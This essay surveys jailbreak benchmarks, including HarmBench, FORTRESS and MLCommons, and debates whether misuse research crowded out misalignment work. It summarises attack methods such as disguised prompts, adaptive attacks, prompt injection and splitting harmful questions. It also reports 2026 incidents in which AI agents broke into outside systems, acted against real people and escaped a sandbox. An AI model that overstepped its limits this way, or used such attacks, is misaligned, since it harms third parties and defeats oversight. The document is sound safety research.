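HarmBench shows more clearly than most papers how outside demand shaped its content. Its benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. They said their categories roughly matched the main concerns in recent regulation and in lawsuits against AI companies. Nearly a fifth of the behaviours involve reproducing copyrighted text, a much bigger concern for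 publishers and their lawyers than for people who fear catastrophe.

HarmBench measures the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attempts that produce the behaviour. Except in copyright cases, a language model trained as a judge classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and it agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. A reply can count as a success even if it includes warnings, but not if it is vague or harmless.

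The score does not measure whether the help would work. A clear attempt to write malware counts as a success even if the code contains errors. The researchers included many tasks that would be hard to complete with a search engine, but did not require this of every task. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing to help, but is a poor measure of uplift.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) collected 100 behaviours that matched OpenAI's usage policies and published a leaderboard of attacks and defences. One company's rules thus helped set the goal for academic researchers. StrongREJECT, another 2024 benchmark, argued that yes-or-no scoring can exaggerate an attack's success, because a jailbroken model may answer without saying anything useful. It also scored how specific and convincing a reply was, according to Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) in *MLCommons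 Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

FORTRESS, from 2025, shifted the emphasis to national security and based its categories on American and international law. For each jailbreak prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply named specific ingredients for an explosive. Three language models answer each question by majority vote, and the reply's risk score is the percentage of yes answers.

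Knight and colleagues also calculated the risk from an attacker who could choose the most vulnerable model for each prompt. That attacker would score 89 out of 100, compared with 78 for an attacker limited to the single most vulnerable model.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons develops benchmarks that it hopes will become industry standards. It says its jailbreak test is meant for policymakers and regulators as well as developers and researchers. An earlier version of the test covered 39 models, and all of them were less safe under attack than their ordinary safety ratings indicated.

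Version 1.0, published in October 2026, uses 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and weapons of mass harm. It works in four steps:

1. The testers send a model each prompt unchanged.
2. They disguise the same prompts with known jailbreaks and send them again.
3. Automated judges rate each reply from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 for how much it helps someone carry it out. A 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, except for privacy and sexual content, where only the second scale applies.
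4. The testers subtract the percentage of safe replies under attack from the percentage without an attack. They call the difference the resilience gap.

Across eight open-weight models, the average share of safe replies fell from 88.92% to 81.35%. The drop was largest for violent crime and weapons.

The gap can mislead readers who ignore how safe a model is without an attack. Suppose one model gives safe replies to 99% of plain prompts and 89% of disguised ones, while another does so for 60% and 58%. The second model has the smaller gap, two points instead of ten, but is far more dangerous. Maple and colleagues therefore report safety grades both with and without attacks.

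Three of the eight models gave safer replies under attack. They may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused without considering the request inside it, as GPT-3.5 did with DAN-style prompts in November 2023. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have misunderstood the prompts, the judges may have made mistakes, or the models may really be robust.

On this benchmark, a reply can count as unsafe for praising a crime or for explaining how to commit it, and a success does not show which occurred. The benchmark also leaves out long conversations, images and agents that use tools. Its automated judges still made more errors than the team wanted, often by marking safe replies as unsafe. Nine people who rated 40 replies agreed well on which were unsafe (a reliability of 0.88) but less well on the two underlying scales (0.54 and 0.63).

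JailbreakBench publishes its prompts so that others can repeat the tests. Maple and colleagues keep theirs secret, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to make it harder for developers to cheat by training a model to refuse those exact prompts. But this means most outsiders have to trust the results.

### Can researchers measure progress?

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr doubt that better benchmarks will solve the underlying problem. They argue in *Position* that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than it was for image classifiers.

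An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label, and a computer can find strong attacks quickly. A chatbot's attacker can write anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness. Automated searches also work less well on text, so people still often find the best attacks.

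A company's filter can get a nearly perfect score while missing dangerous replies if it resembles the judge used to evaluate it, because both may miss the same ones. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two research teams may unknowingly test different systems.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to suit each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time on HarmBench. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of tasks, compared with 69% for an automated search.

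These results are strong evidence that a defence's low score against old attacks is a poor predictor of its score against new ones. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the team tested only two of the 12 defences against them. Most of the others faced prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The researchers also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, to find out whether each defence could fail, not how long it would hold. They still thought filters were worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

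Rando and colleagues set out several replies from the field's defenders. One is that researchers have finally left toy problems for real ones, so they should expect slow progress. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than classifying images, since a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless ones.

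The best reply is that newer models are harder to attack. In AISI's tests of biological safeguards, the time needed to get past them rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks may now fail more often, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Their criticism is decisive if the goal is a model that never fails, but the added time is a real improvement if the goal is to delay an attacker until the company notices.

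### Were jailbreaks just easy to measure?

A rival explanation for the growth of jailbreak research is that it quickly produces publishable numbers. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Rando complained that jailbreaks were becoming "a new ImageNet competition", referring to the contest to label photographs most accurately. He criticised papers that slightly alter a known attack to raise its success rate by 5%, and wanted researchers to look for new kinds of weakness instead.

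This is consistent with his argument that robustness is hard to measure, because it is easy to produce a success rate for a jailbreak but hard to produce a meaningful one.

Demand seems to have influenced which subjects researchers chose. Convenience probably explains why so many papers use similar experiments, but it can't easily explain why researchers left image classifiers, where success was even easier to measure. It also doesn't explain why HarmBench covers copyright and weapons, which the paper links to lawsuits and regulation.

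### Did misuse work displace misalignment work?

Researchers who look for more jailbreaks have less time to study other problems. Rando thinks the field has a bigger one: "we do not know how to ensure that LLMs behave the way we want". Some of his colleagues replied that jailbreak research can "create a larger community and build knowledge" that may lead to breakthroughs. He largely agreed, but still wanted people to choose more promising problems where they could.

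Rando was criticising repetitive papers, and did not claim that misuse research had taken people away from studying misalignment. Jan Leike came closer to that claim when OpenAI closed the Superalignment team he had led, but he blamed "shiny products" rather than work on misuse.

Misuse research displaces misalignment research only if the same people or money would otherwise have gone to misalignment. That is doubtful for people like Dave Willner, who came from content moderation, and Carlini, who came from attacking image classifiers. Money and senior managers' attention are easier to divert, but companies don't publish how they divide either between misuse and misalignment.

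The two subjects also overlap, and Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team planned to study both. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post, goes further and treats jailbreaks as a sign that models have not learned the goals their developers intended. One commenter agreed that jailbreaks were easy to find but disputed the post's theory of "inner misalignment". The objection is reasonable, because a model that believes a false story about a novelist may have made a mistake without having aims of its own.

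Some tools protect against both human misuse and harm that an AI agent causes on its own. A system that monitors an agent's actions can stop the agent in either case. A classifier that looks for harmful requests is much less useful when the agent causes harm without being asked to.

### The summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, it came to light that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, and agents in one of AISI's tests had acted against real people. None of these incidents involved a person misusing the AI. If demand had kept researchers focused on misuse, the incidents gave them a strong reason to return to misalignment.

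HarmBench, FORTRESS and the MLCommons benchmark would probably have given no warning of the harm at Hugging Face, because they test how models reply to harmful requests. The testers at Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose, and the harm came from what the agents did to carry out the task.

Companies and governments changed some of their priorities. OpenAI added monitoring and safety reviews and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provides the best evidence that the incidents mattered, because it links its changes to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's transfer of staff to security isn't evidence of this, because it began in April.

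The benchmarks changed less. When FAR.AI launched its leaderboard on 29 July, it cited an experimental model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as a reason for better safeguards against misuse. Its tests consisted of harmful requests. In October, Maple and colleagues still excluded agents from their benchmark. For the next version they planned better human ratings, a wider choice of models and more kinds of jailbreak, though they said the benchmark's intended scope was broader than its current limits.

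Neither project is a fair test of how researchers responded, because both teams must have planned most of their work before July. New research on misalignment could also take a year or more to appear.

The companies' first changes mostly serve to contain agents and do little to explain why they misbehaved. Monitoring, access limits and reviews before release were already part of the defence against misuse, so developers could extend them quickly to their own agents. This supports the view that work on misuse built tools that also help contain misbehaving agents. It is also consistent with the worry that too little attention still goes to the harder question of how to train a model that doesn't need such close monitoring.
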